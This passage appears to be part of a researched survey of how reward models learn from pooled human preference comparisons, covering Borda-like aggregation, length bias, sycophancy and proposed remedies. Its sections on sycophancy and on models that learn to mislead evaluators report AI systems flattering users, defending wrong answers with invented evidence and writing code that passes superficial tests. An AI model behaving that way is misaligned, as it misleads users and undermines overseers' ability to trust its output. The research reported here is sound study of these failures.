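| k | How often a person picks a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Best guarantee of any rule | Upper limit for Borda |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The worst case gets worse when raters are more careful, because their choices contain less of the noise that shows how strongly they feel. When k is high, someone who prefers A by 0.5 and someone who prefers it by 1 both pick it almost every time, so their choices look alike.

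A small example shows why no rule avoids this problem. Take k = 5, and suppose that 20% of people value A at 1 and every other response at 0, while the remaining 80% value A at 0 and every other response at 0.1. A and every other response then each win 50% of their comparisons, to the nearest whole percent. The average value of A is 0.20 and that of any other response is 0.08, but if the numbers were adjusted slightly, nothing in the pooled choices would distinguish A from the rest.

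Borda's true worst case lies between the two limits in the table. Gölz and colleagues show that, as k grows, it is at least about k, twice the best possible guarantee of about k/2. Nash learning from human feedback achieves that best guarantee. It looks for a mixture of responses that no other permitted mixture would beat on average, instead of using a single score. In the example with three responses, it would choose A, which beats both of the others. It would still choose B in the example where 20% cared ten times as much, because it uses the same choices as every other method.

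The gap between the two methods widens once training has to keep the model close to its starting point. Suppose that nearly all comparisons involve C, a kind of response that the starting model almost never writes, so that the trained model is effectively limited to A and B. Let k be 5 again:

| | Value of A | Value of B | Value of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% of people | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3% of people | 0 | 1 | 0 |

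In a direct comparison, 71% would pick A over B. But A wins only 3.2% of its comparisons with C, while B wins 3.6%, helped by the few people who like it a lot. If C appears 150 times as often as A or B, B scores higher than A, although B's average value is 0.03 and A's is 0.19. Gölz and colleagues prove that this kind of loss in average value can grow exponentially with k, and that it can grow without limit when the two responses in a pair are not drawn independently.

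These are worst cases, and the proofs don't establish how often real populations come near them. The exponential result also requires the compared responses to differ greatly from what the model writes. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad the outcome can be when the compared responses come from the starting model, as is common. They are more worried about Arena, which ranks models with the same formula and deliberately shows new and highly ranked models more often. In principle, the top model on such a leaderboard could be much less useful to the average visitor than one ranked below it.

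### When everyone agrees and the score still differs

If every rater prefers A to B, any sensible rule should rank A higher. The Borda count always does, but a reward model may not, because it can't score each response independently. To score new responses, it has to calculate scores from features that responses share.

In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) examined the simplest case, in which the score and each rater's own values are weighted sums of known features. Assuming complete rankings from every rater, they proved that minimizing the Bradley-Terry loss, or one of a broad family of similar losses, can produce a ranking that violates a unanimous preference. The result can also differ from the majority's ranking when a majority agrees on every pair and the model could have expressed that ranking.

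A simplified version of the construction uses two features, detail and accuracy. Response A has 2 units of detail and 1 of accuracy, B has 1 of each, and C has neither. Of the raters, 60% value a unit of accuracy at 3 and a unit of detail at 1, so they rank A, B, C. The other 40% care only about brevity and rank C, B, A. A fourth response, D, has 0.01 less detail than C and 0.005 more accuracy. Everyone prefers D to C, because the majority gains more from the accuracy than it loses in detail and the minority likes the shorter text.

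The best Bradley-Terry fit gives detail a weight of about 0.19 and accuracy a weight of about 0.13, so D scores slightly lower than C. These weights mainly reflect the comparisons between A, B and the two short responses, where the features differ by whole units and the raters disagree. The one comparison on which all the raters agree has little influence on the weights because the differences in its features are so small.

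The reversal in this example is only about 0.001, which would hardly affect training. Ge and colleagues show that such failures exist but stress that their results are theoretical. Real reward models also learn their features during training, though Halpern and colleagues report that Hollender and Kraiczy have since extended the result to richer models. Ge and colleagues designed a rule that avoids both failures by ranking responses by how many majority contests they win, while respecting every unanimous preference. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) investigates what is lost by imposing the two requirements.

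### Fitting one imaginary rater to two real ones

The Bradley-Terry formula can also describe one person's behaviour. In *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023) assume that a rater has an implicit probability distribution over responses, with more probability on the ones she likes, and chooses between two responses in proportion to their probabilities, as in Luce's choice axiom. If so, the fitted score r is the logarithm of the response's probability, up to a constant, and a model that writes responses in proportion to exp(r) reproduces her preferences exactly. They call it annotator misspecification when raters don't behave as the formula assumes.

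In their main example, one person likes iced coffee and another likes hot coffee. The researchers repeatedly picked one of them at random, offered that person two coffees at random temperatures, and recorded the choice but not who made it. The model fitted to these choices served lukewarm coffee, which neither person wanted.

The Borda count helps explain this. On the researchers' scale, temperatures run from -10 to 10, with the two favourites at -2.5 and 2.5. Suppose for simplicity that each person always picks the coffee closer to their favourite and that both choose equally often. A coffee at 2.5 beats every alternative for one person and half of them for the other, an average of 75%. A coffee at 0 beats 75% of the alternatives for each person. The score is therefore flat between the two favourites, and the model produces all temperatures in that range about equally often.

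Dumoulin and colleagues found the same pattern in text. They built two artificial raters from language models, one trained on sentences of up to 20 tokens and the other on sentences of 30 to 50. A third model, trained on a mixture of the two raters' choices, wrote medium-length sentences much more often than either rater's own model did. When a single artificial rater who liked both short and long sentences made all the choices, the trained model wrote both and avoided medium-length ones. The two datasets covered the same range of tastes, but only the second came from one rater who held them all, as the formula assumes.

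All the raters in these experiments were simulated. Dumoulin and colleagues separated the two coffee drinkers without knowing who had made each choice, but the same approach failed on the sentences.

### The case for pooling

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no method of combining people's rankings into one can always respect unanimous preferences, judge each pair without regard to other options, and avoid handing the decision to one person. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) presents this theorem as the start of modern social choice theory and gives an example in which one majority prefers A to B, another prefers B to C, and a third prefers C to A. A rule that follows the majority on every pair can't produce a ranking in this case. Borda always produces one, but it lets C influence how A and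 B rank against each other.

The result of that contest is also defensible. A is the favourite of 51% of raters but the last choice of 49%, while everyone ranks B first or second. If each step down a rater's ranking is an equal loss in value, B's average value is much higher. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as favouring broad acceptability over deep support. A product that answers the same question for millions of people may well be right to aim for an answer that nobody strongly objects to. Halpern and colleagues also report the standard criticism that such a rule favours bland responses over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike.

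Siththaranjan and colleagues produced both effects in a simulation. Options numbered up to 0.8 were worth their own number, while options above 0.8 were equally likely to be worth twice their number or nothing. The average value therefore kept rising up to 1, but the learned score followed the Borda count and dropped sharply at 0.8. A cautious developer might welcome that drop for medical advice but regret it for poems.

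Counting each choice once also keeps people from gaining influence by exaggerating how strongly they feel. They could do so under a rule that added up strength of feeling, because it would depend on what they reported. Siththaranjan and colleagues themselves warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

Pooling is easiest to justify when disagreement comes from error. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted score ranks responses by their average value if each rater's deviation from that average is random, independent from one response to the next, and equally spread for every response, and if a mild technical condition holds. Slips of attention may come close to meeting these conditions. Tastes usually don't, because someone who likes one short list probably likes others. Shared mistakes don't either, such as when most raters believe a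 fluent falsehood.

### Which conditions decide the matter

Disagreement over values need not spoil the score if people on both sides care roughly equally. The Pell Grant case goes wrong because one side has roughly ten times as much at stake. A developer can't see this difference in the choices, but can often guess it from the subject. Few people will suffer much from a joke they dislike, but a wrong answer about benefits, medicines or legal rights may seriously harm a minority.

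Hidden context is much less of a threat when it can be inferred from the prompt than when it divides people who read the same prompt. Reward models trained on Anthropic's combined helpfulness and harmlessness choices can usually infer from the prompt which instruction applied. To study the problem, Siththaranjan and colleagues therefore had to use GPT-3.5 to relabel a random half of the data according to the opposite instruction.

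Of these conditions, developers have the most direct control over which candidate responses are compared. If the candidates resemble the responses that the trained model will choose between, a stray response like C is less likely to decide the outcome. Developers can check for this problem by comparing fitted choice shares with observed ones. If the fitted model predicts 67% for a pair on which raters split 49 to 51, its prediction reflects B's record against other responses. This check requires several raters per pair.

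A developer can't tell from the pooled score whether raters disagree because of error or because their values differ, as with the two populations that had the same 70% choice share. Siththaranjan and colleagues therefore propose learning a distribution of scores for each response instead of a single number, so that disagreement is at least visible.

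## What do models learn from pooled choices?

Pooling discards much of what raters think, but the first language models trained on pooled choices clearly improved. Stiennon and colleagues had raters score summaries of Reddit posts from 1 to 7. Their largest model trained on choices, with 6.7 billion parameters, received an overall score of 7 for 45% of its summaries, compared with 20% for a model of the same size that had only imitated human summaries and 23% for the human summaries. The model trained on choices also scored higher on accuracy, coherence and especially coverage, meaning how much of the important information a summary keeps.

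Coverage is easier in a longer summary, and the trained model wrote longer ones. After the team adjusted for length, raters still preferred its summaries to human-written ones about 65% of the time, down about 5 percentage points. Length explained about a third of the model's lead over the imitator.

InstructGPT also improved on measures other than human preference. On tasks that required it to use only information from a given text, it made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues found that it gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common falsehoods. It produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs when asked to be respectful, but did no better on two tests of social bias. Comparisons don't account for all of these gains, because InstructGPT had first learned to imitate responses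 written by contractors.

### How training enlarges a small lean

Suppose 55 of 100 raters pick A over B. The estimated score difference is ln(55/45), or 0.20. The penalised-training rule described earlier multiplies the odds of A against B by exp(0.20/β), which is about 55 when β = 0.05. If training reaches the optimum, a model that was equally likely to write either response will write A about 98% of the time.

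| β | A's share if it started at 50% | If it started at 10% | If it started at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 12% | 1% |
| 0.2 | 73% | 23% | 3% |
| 0.1 | 88% | 45% | 7% |
| 0.05 | 98% | 86% | 36% |

If 55 of 100 raters choose response A and 45 choose B, the trained model will hardly ever produce B, even for the 45 who chose it. The result is the same whether the 55 shared a mild taste, made a common mistake, or had no preference and took the shorter response.

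For a single pair, a 55-45 split could easily be luck, since a fair coin lands heads at least 55 times in 100 about 18% of the time. The same lean across thousands of pairs is much less likely to be luck. If longer responses win 55% of the time across those pairs, the reward model can learn to score longer responses higher, and training can then favor length on every prompt.

Developers can get a similar effect without further training by sampling several responses and keeping the one with the highest score. Only the order of the scores matters here. If a model writes A half the time and B the other half, and A scores higher by any amount, the best of four samples will be A 94% of the time.

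### Longer answers

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) studied how a preference for length grows during training. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on three public datasets and compared responses of similar length before and after training to see how much of the gain in score did not come from length.

| Dataset | Where the labels came from | Longer response won | Average length, before and after | Share of score gain not due to length |
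|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | Human comparisons | 55.7% | 100 to 230 tokens | 2% |
| Stack | Upvotes on technical answers | 59.6% | 203 to 257 tokens | 53% |
| RLCD | Software, without raters | 63.1% | 59 to 94 tokens | 27% |

On WebGPT, where people preferred longer responses about as often as in the 55-45 example, the model's responses more than doubled in length, and almost all of the gain in score came from the added length.

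The team then replaced the reward model with a formula that scored responses only by how close they came to a target length. On WebGPT, a panel of language models standing in for human judges preferred the resulting answers to the starting model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% when the real reward model was used. Any preference these judges have for long answers can't fully explain the result, because the longest of eight answers from the starting model won only 48% of the time. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty for moving away from the starting model stopped the trained model from padding its answers with repetition, so it had to add description.

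The reward models made few confident predictions, and these mostly followed length, even when they were wrong. Removing the length imbalance from the data had mixed results. On WebGPT, the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. On Stack, the model trained on balanced data wrote much shorter answers, and 57% of the time the judges preferred them to the standard model's answers.

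The experiments show that training can enlarge a modest preference for longer responses. Such a preference doesn't come only from human choices, since it was strongest in RLCD, which contains none.

More recent work on HH-RLHF suggests that length acts together with other features. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, gave reward models explicit measures of length, refusal, toxicity and similarity to the prompt. The best score rose from below 0.74 to 0.84, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Each feature had only a weak effect by itself, and combinations mattered more. All four measures can be calculated from the text, so the improvement suggests that the ordinary reward models had failed to use some of the information in the text.

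### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy was widespread among the AI assistants of 2023. Sharma, Tong and colleagues tested five of them in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). When a user suggested a wrong answer but said they were unsure, the worst-affected model's accuracy fell by as much as 27%. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

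To test whether human choices encouraged this, the team had GPT-4 compare the responses in 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful or closer to the user's beliefs. They then used a regression to estimate how each feature affected a response's chance of winning when the others were equal. Together the features predicted 71.3% of new choices, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model. No single feature changed the chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest features, although truthfulness also helped.

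Six points would turn an even split into 56 to 44, a slightly larger lean than in the earlier example. Optimising had mixed effects on this lean. When the researchers used the reward model for Claude 2 to pick the best of up to 32 responses, the chosen responses were less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake. But during reinforcement learning, the model became more likely to repeat users' mistakes and to praise work because the user liked it. The model was already somewhat sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so earlier stages of training must have contributed.

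The team also wrote responses to 266 common misconceptions. The reward model scored a persuasive response that agreed with the user above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction that explained the error usually scored higher than the sycophantic response, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored lower 45% of the time. Crowdworkers without internet access also preferred the explained corrections overall, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. These workers were judging a stranger's mistake, so a wish to hear their own views confirmed can't fully explain their choices. However, the sycophantic responses were unusually persuasive because the researchers had selected each from 4,096 attempts.

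### When a lean towards agreement grows

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training will increase agreement with a false belief. For a given prompt, they divide the possible responses into those that agree with the user and those that correct the user. In the notation used here, the penalised-training rule gives

new odds of agreeing = old odds × (average of exp(r/β) for agreeing responses / average of exp(r/β) for correcting responses)

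Agreement grows whenever the ratio is above 1. With a large β, this roughly means that agreeing responses score higher on average, but with a small β, a few very high scores can dominate the ratio. Suppose all correcting responses score 1.0, while 95% of agreeing responses score 0.8 and the other 5%, which are exceptionally charming, score 1.5. If the model starts out agreeing half the time, training with β = 1 reduces this to 46%, but training with β = 0.1 raises it to 88%, even though corrections have the higher average score. A developer who checked only the average scores, or tested only light training (large β), would wrongly expect training with β = 0.1 to reduce agreement.

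The effect also depends on the starting model. If that model almost never agrees with a particular falsehood, training has little agreement to increase, as in the last column of the table of β values.

Shapira and colleagues trace the scores back to raters through the average log-odds with which agreeing responses beat correcting ones. This is different from counting wins. If agreement wins 55% of the time in nine out of ten kinds of pair and 5% of the time in the tenth, the average is

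0.9 × ln(55/45) + 0.1 × ln(5/95) = -0.11

The reward model will then favour corrections on average, even though raters narrowly prefer agreement in most pairs.

To measure how often real reward models score agreement above correction, the team added a user's false belief to factual questions and had a model write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each. Public reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. Choosing the highest-scoring response from larger and larger samples made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the rest, as the theory predicts. The experiment started with finished reward models, so it shows the effects of a bias towards agreement but not whether raters caused it.

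Subtracting a fixed amount from the score of every agreeing response would cancel the growth. In the example with β = 0.1, the amount is 0.20. The developer would need a reliable way to detect both false beliefs and agreement, and a model might learn to agree in ways the detector missed. Shapira and colleagues did not test the correction in training. They also suspect that bias is worse when the person who wrote the prompt judges the responses, because that person may share the mistaken belief, but this is also untested.

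Hiring more raters does not remove a bias that they all share. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that shared working conditions can push raters' judgements in the same direction. These raters would still agree with one another and so pass the usual quality checks.

### How strongly do raters favour agreement?

A model should agree with users who are right, so a preference for agreement isn't necessarily a preference for flattery. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) accounted for this by having a language model judge whether each user's claim was valid and how far each response agreed with it. The last column is calculated from their figures.

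| Dataset | Winner agreed more | Equal | Winner agreed less | Win rate of the more agreeable response, ignoring equal pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 52% |

The preference for agreement was often largest when the user was right. When the user was wrong, it varied by dataset. For mistaken moral or interpersonal claims, the more agreeable response won more often than it lost in Arena (by 23.4 percentage points) and HH-RLHF (by 3.4 points), but lost more often than it won in Community Alignment (by 2.3 points). Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple account that raters generally prefer agreement and so teach models to flatter.

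That seems to describe the labels correctly, but a weak preference in the labels may become stronger in the model. A 59% win rate is a stronger preference than a 55 to 45 split. The outcome depends on whether the reward model learns that agreement is good only when the user is right or that it is always good. The researchers recognise this risk, but they did not train models on the labels, so the study can't show which of these a model would learn.

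People may also like flattery that does them no good. Myra Cheng, Cinoo Lee and colleagues studied AI advice on personal conflicts in experiments with more than 1,600 people, published in *Science* in 2026. People who received sycophantic replies became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the replies higher and were more willing to use the system again. Each person rated only one kind of reply. People who saw a flattering reply beside a frank one might have noticed what the flattering one left out.

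### More convincing without being more correct

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training makes errors harder to spot. They trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. Thirty-five experienced readers judged the answers, with three minutes for each. Ten students with programming experience judged the programs, with ten minutes for each, and could run them. Evaluators earned a bonus for correct judgements.

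| Task and training signal | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model trained on Arena comparisons | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Questions, reward model trained on judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | Up 18.3 points |

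Approval rose in all three cases, but correctness barely improved. In the second row, evaluators did worse than if they had guessed randomly between the two possible answers. The question-answering models had learned to defend wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the simple tests evaluators tended to run.

Only the first row involves a reward model trained on side-by-side choices between chatbot responses. The programming result came from an automatic test, so a model can learn to satisfy a superficial check without any comparison data. Time limits also matter, because the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, far more than most people can read in three minutes, and evaluators had to rely heavily on the model's own argument. People with more time would probably have caught more errors, but paid raters often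 work quickly too.

### Llama 4 and the Arena leaderboard

When a leaderboard ranks models by popularity, companies can also tune and select models to win votes. In April 2025 Meta announced Llama 4 Maverick with an Arena score of 1417, which put it in second place. The score belonged to an experimental chat version, which Arena later said Meta had customised for human preference. The downloadable version later entered the leaderboard in 32nd place.

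*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reported that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on Arena before the release. Private testing lets a company publish only its best result, which inflates the score even if no voter behaves oddly. If 27 variants are equally good and the random error in each score has a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score will be about 20 points too high on average. If some variants really are more popular, choosing the top scorer also favors whatever makes them popular, whether accuracy or cheerful formatting.

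The study suggests that some of the leaderboard's problems emerged gradually through design choices and concessions to large companies. Arena disputed the study's conclusions and said that all developers were welcome to submit more models. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes a related risk, that models overfit to the formats and subjects popular on Arena.

The Llama 4 case therefore involved both a model tuned to please voters and Meta's choice of which version to enter. Better-informed votes might have reduced the problem with tuning, but only rules about testing and disclosure could ensure that people could download the same model that was ranked.

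### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's best-known episode of sycophancy involved a different kind of feedback. On 25 April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the new version praised and agreed with users excessively. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, which OpenAI published on 2 May, said the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each rating applies to one response, so it isn't a pairwise choice. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It did not say how much of that main signal came from comparisons between responses.

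A different kind of comparison influenced the decision to release the update. OpenAI had given the new model to a small group of users in an A/B test, which compares how different groups respond to different versions, and the results looked good. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update.

Shapira and colleagues consider such accounts consistent with their theory, because a company that gives too much weight to short-term approval will amplify whatever wins approval. The episode supports that general point, but it is poor evidence against side-by-side comparisons because the signal OpenAI singled out was a separate rating.

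### Sycophancy without human comparisons

A model can also learn from an AI judge to agree too readily. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model write grading instructions for 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, and trained a small Llama model on the resulting AI judgements. The instructions for social harmony rewarded responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong", a rule that did not come from human choices.

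After training with instructions that emphasised these values, the models agreed inappropriately on 39.9% of test prompts, compared with 36.9% for instructions that emphasised the opposite values and 37.9% for neutral ones. The difference was small but appeared for all 20 values. The researchers had picked these 20 values because they seemed likely to cause problems, whereas 20 randomly chosen values had effects in both directions.

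Information about the user can increase a model's agreement even after training. The same team tested 14 models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude 4.6 Opus, with and without a paragraph describing the user. Adding the description just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7.0 percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A description of somebody else made little difference.

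Without any description, the models agreed inappropriately between 0.18% and 47.9% of the time. The test used invented users and messages written to provoke agreement, so these figures don't show how often the models flatter people in ordinary use. Some models almost never agreed inappropriately even under that pressure, but we can't tell from the study which parts of their training made the difference.

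## What can be added to the method so that reasons are kept?

A developer who trains a model only on which responses raters chose can't teach it why they chose them. Most remedies ask raters for more than a choice, and a few change how the reward model uses the choices. They differ widely in cost, and some make the data easier to understand without making the reward model better at predicting choices.

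### Scores for each criterion

A developer could ask raters which response is more accurate, which has the better tone and which is safer, as well as which they prefer overall. The developer could then spot a case like the one in which response A won the vote even though most raters thought B was better on all three.

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) published preference data with written reasons in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. Raters scored each of two responses on five-point scales for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They then chose the better response, said whether it was slightly better, better or much better, and explained their choice in writing. They could mark both responses as invalid but could not call them equal, because the team wanted them to look harder for differences.

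The team trained reward models on different parts of the data, starting each time from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model. It tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 comparisons with known winners.

| What the reward model learned from | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Choices | 91.5 |
| Choices, weighted by strength | 92.7 |
| Ratings for all five qualities | 92.4 |
| Ratings for helpfulness only | 93.0 |
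| Helpfulness ratings, then weighted choices | 93.7 |

The weighting multiplies the Bradley-Terry loss by 1, 2 or 3, so one "much better" choice counts as much as three "slightly better" choices. A plain label doesn't record strength of preference, and recording it helped here. Ratings and choices also seem to contain different information. Raters still preferred one response in 45.5% of the pairs whose responses had the same helpfulness score.

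Although the four extra qualities did not improve the score, a developer can use them to find responses that raters considered detailed but wrong. Ratings also have a fixed meaning, from "not helpful" to "perfectly helpful", which Bradley-Terry scores lack. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend models trained on ratings for discarding responses that fall below a set standard.

Ratings of separate qualities can still influence one another, as when Hosking's crowdworkers marked irrelevant answers as less factual. Developers can also collect rich data and then discard much of it. To prepare the choices for training, Wang's team kept the raters' three most similar answers for each pair, dropped the 10% of pairs where even those differed widely, and left out another 22% where the average was about zero. Agreement, measured by a version of kappa, rose from 0.49 to 0.88 because the team had removed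 most of the cases in which raters disagreed.

### Criteria that raters write themselves

A fixed list of qualities can't anticipate everything that matters for a particular prompt. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four responses to each of up to 20 prompts on contested subjects. They explained their rankings, scored the criteria they were given and could add their own.

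*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) turned the criteria into rubrics for 986 prompts. Participants had scored each criterion from -10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this). For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion is that the model should leave out religious commentary unless the user wants it, and another is that it should include relevant Islamic context. Choices alone could not have shown that people wanted these two conflicting things.

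To score a response, the team adds up the contributions of the criteria it satisfies and divides by the highest total possible. Each criterion contributes

average rating × (number of people who rated it)^(1/4)

A criterion that 16 people rate at 6 on average contributes 12 to the score, and one that a single person wrote and rated at 10 contributes 10. But if eight people rate a criterion 8 and eight rate it -8, it contributes nothing, just like a criterion nobody cares about. The disagreement is visible in the full dataset but not in the score. A shorter version of the dataset keeps up to four popular, compatible criteria per prompt, and the researchers say it often reflects the dominant views among participants.

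In a follow-up, 982 people ranked new responses to 140 of the prompts. The response with the higher rubric score won just over 60% of individual comparisons, and the scores matched the crowd's average ordering on about three quarters of pairs. The rubrics therefore capture something people want, including people who had no part in writing them. It's less certain that they capture the reasons for the original rankings, because participants saw and wrote the criteria only after ranking the responses.

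### Asking which features mattered

Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, asked about individual features of the options as well as the options themselves. In their main task, people chose between mushrooms that differed in six features, such as colour, shape and smell. A rater might say that she prefers mushroom A, and also that she prefers A's colour but B's smell. The reward model learns from both kinds of answer through a combined loss:

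loss = (1 - β) × loss on whole mushrooms + β × loss on features

Here β is simply the weight on the feature questions, which the researchers set to 0.5.

They also asked raters to describe what had mattered, and assumed that anything a rater left out was irrelevant to that choice. If a rater mentions only three of the six features, software can swap the values of any or all of the other three between the mushrooms and keep her answer, which gives seven more comparisons from one judgement. This corrects a problem described earlier, in which a feature gets credit because it happens to accompany the one raters care about.

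In simulations, the method needed fewer comparisons than ordinary choices to learn an accurate score, especially when only one feature mattered. A study of 36 people gave similar results. The 12 who described what mattered did not take significantly longer or report more frustration than the 12 who only chose. The 12 who had to compare every feature without describing what mattered took longer and found the task more frustrating.

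These groups are too small to rule out a moderate negative effect. More importantly, the researchers had taught participants a formula for how tasty each mushroom was. The study shows that people can report a rule they have just been given, which is easier than knowing their own reasons.

The features of a chatbot response are also harder to separate than those of a mushroom. If a rater says she picked the sympathetic career advice for its tone, the method assumes that length was irrelevant. To use that assumption, someone would have to shorten that response and lengthen the other without changing the tone of either. Peng, Sun and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty and note that some preferences don't break down into features at all, as when someone prefers a football to a basketball without caring about size or bounciness in general.

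### Asking for a reason

In a written rationale, people can mention qualities that no developer thought to ask about. Wang and colleagues tested whether rationales help a reward model by training one to compare two responses in writing before naming the winner. It scored 88.1 on RewardBench. A model trained in the same format to name only the winner scored 90.0, and both did worse than the models in the table above.

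The rationales therefore seem to have made prediction slightly worse. The researchers suggest that the model can infer why a response is better in a way that helps it more than people's explanations do. But they trained it on fewer than 7,000 pairs with free-form rationales, and they say a larger dataset or more structured guidance could change the result.

Rationales have been more useful to people deciding what a model should do. OpenAI used them to revise its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. In one procedure, a researcher read the responses and drafted a change, and a model then checked whether participants' reasons supported the change, contradicted it or didn't address it. OpenAI could not have done this check with rankings alone. It did not ask the participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

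Explaining a choice takes much longer than making one. In *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (Peng, Bigham and Wu, 2026), 20 people compared the same 600 pairs of app screens, which took them 2.5 to 4 hours each. Thirteen of them later explained their choices for 106 pairs on which the group had split almost evenly, which took 3.5 to 5 hours each. That is roughly 15 to 24 seconds per comparison and two to three minutes per explanation, about seven times as long, although the disputed pairs may have needed more thought anyway.

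People may also invent their rationales, since participants in the choice-blindness experiments explained choices they had not made. In the app study, the researchers divided the prompts at random into two halves and scored each person's explanations on four themes. People who stressed readability over visual polish in one half usually did so in the other, with a typical correlation of 0.92. The correlation was 0.84 for simple versus complete screens, but only 0.53 for light versus dark colours. Explanations made up on the spot would be unlikely to match so well. However, someone can give the same wrong explanation every time, so the best check is to change the feature they mention and see whether their choice changes.

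### Cheap additions to the record

Three additions take little extra work: an option for "no preference", some repeated pairs and an anonymous identifier for each rater. The "no preference" option stops a developer from mistaking indifference for a preference. Repeated pairs show how many choices are unstable. If each rater judges 50 pairs, repeating five of them adds 10% to the work. The repeats have to be blind, with no reminder of the first choice. In the app study, people who explained their choices kept 92.7% of them, but the screen had reminded them what they chose.

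Recording an identifier for each rater takes none of the rater's time and shows how differently people use a scale. Peng, Bigham and Wu let people say that one screen was "better" or "much better" than the other. One participant used the milder option for 6% of pairs and another for 99.5%. Without identifiers, a developer would treat the first person's "much better" as a stronger preference than the second person's "better", though the difference may only be habit. But identifiers reduce privacy, because a long record of someone's choices on religion or politics can be sensitive even without a name.

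### Recording how raters read

Researchers can also record raters' behavior without asking them any questions. For *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026), Chang, Gomez and colleagues recorded crowdworkers' mouse movements and used their webcams to estimate where they were looking. The final dataset covers 59 workers, who compared two models' answers in 695 of the recorded exchanges.

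Reward models that saw only the text predicted these choices about 55% of the time. A model that also used reading behaviour reached 64%. Removing the mouse data lowered this to 61%, and removing the gaze data lowered it to 63%. People tended to spend longer on the response they preferred and to read further into it. The 64% is probably too high, because the team selected the 50 most useful features using all its data, including the comparisons it later tested on. With every feature included, accuracy was 61%.

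Chang and colleagues then trained small language models on the predicted preferences, and GPT-4.1-mini scored the results from 1 to 10. Predictions that used mouse data but no gaze data raised average scores by 0.35, while predictions from the text alone raised them by 0.12. The combination of mouse and gaze data, which had predicted choices best, raised them by only 0.19.

Such traces predict the choice but not the reason for it. A long pause could mean admiration, confusion or an interruption. The traces could still rule out some reasons, since a rater who never scrolled down to an error can't have considered it. The researchers warn that their work could encourage companies to track people without consent. The method also needs somebody to read each response, so it can't score new text on its own.

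### Predicting a range of scores

When the extra information was never collected, a developer can at least look for signs that it is missing. Siththaranjan and colleagues designed distributional preference learning for this purpose. It trains on ordinary preference labels but predicts a range of scores for each response:

1. The reward model reads a prompt and a response and gives two numbers, an average score μ and a spread s.
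2. For each stored pair, a formula turns these numbers into the probability that a rater picks A over B.
3. Training minimises the same kind of loss as for an ordinary reward model, but adjusts both the averages and the spreads.
4. The developer treats a large spread as a sign that hidden context affects how people judge the response.

The formula in the second step is

P(A chosen over B) = Φ((μ(A) - μ(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²))

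where Φ(z) is the probability that a draw from a standard normal distribution falls below z. A larger spread on either side moves the prediction towards one half.

A model can learn a response's spread from data that contain only winners by using the response's record against different opponents. For example, two responses that both have an average score of 0 might each face a weak opponent at -2 and a strong one at 2, where both opponents have a spread of 0.5.

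| Response | Beats the weak opponent | Beats the strong opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Average 0, spread 0.5 | 99.8% | 0.2% |
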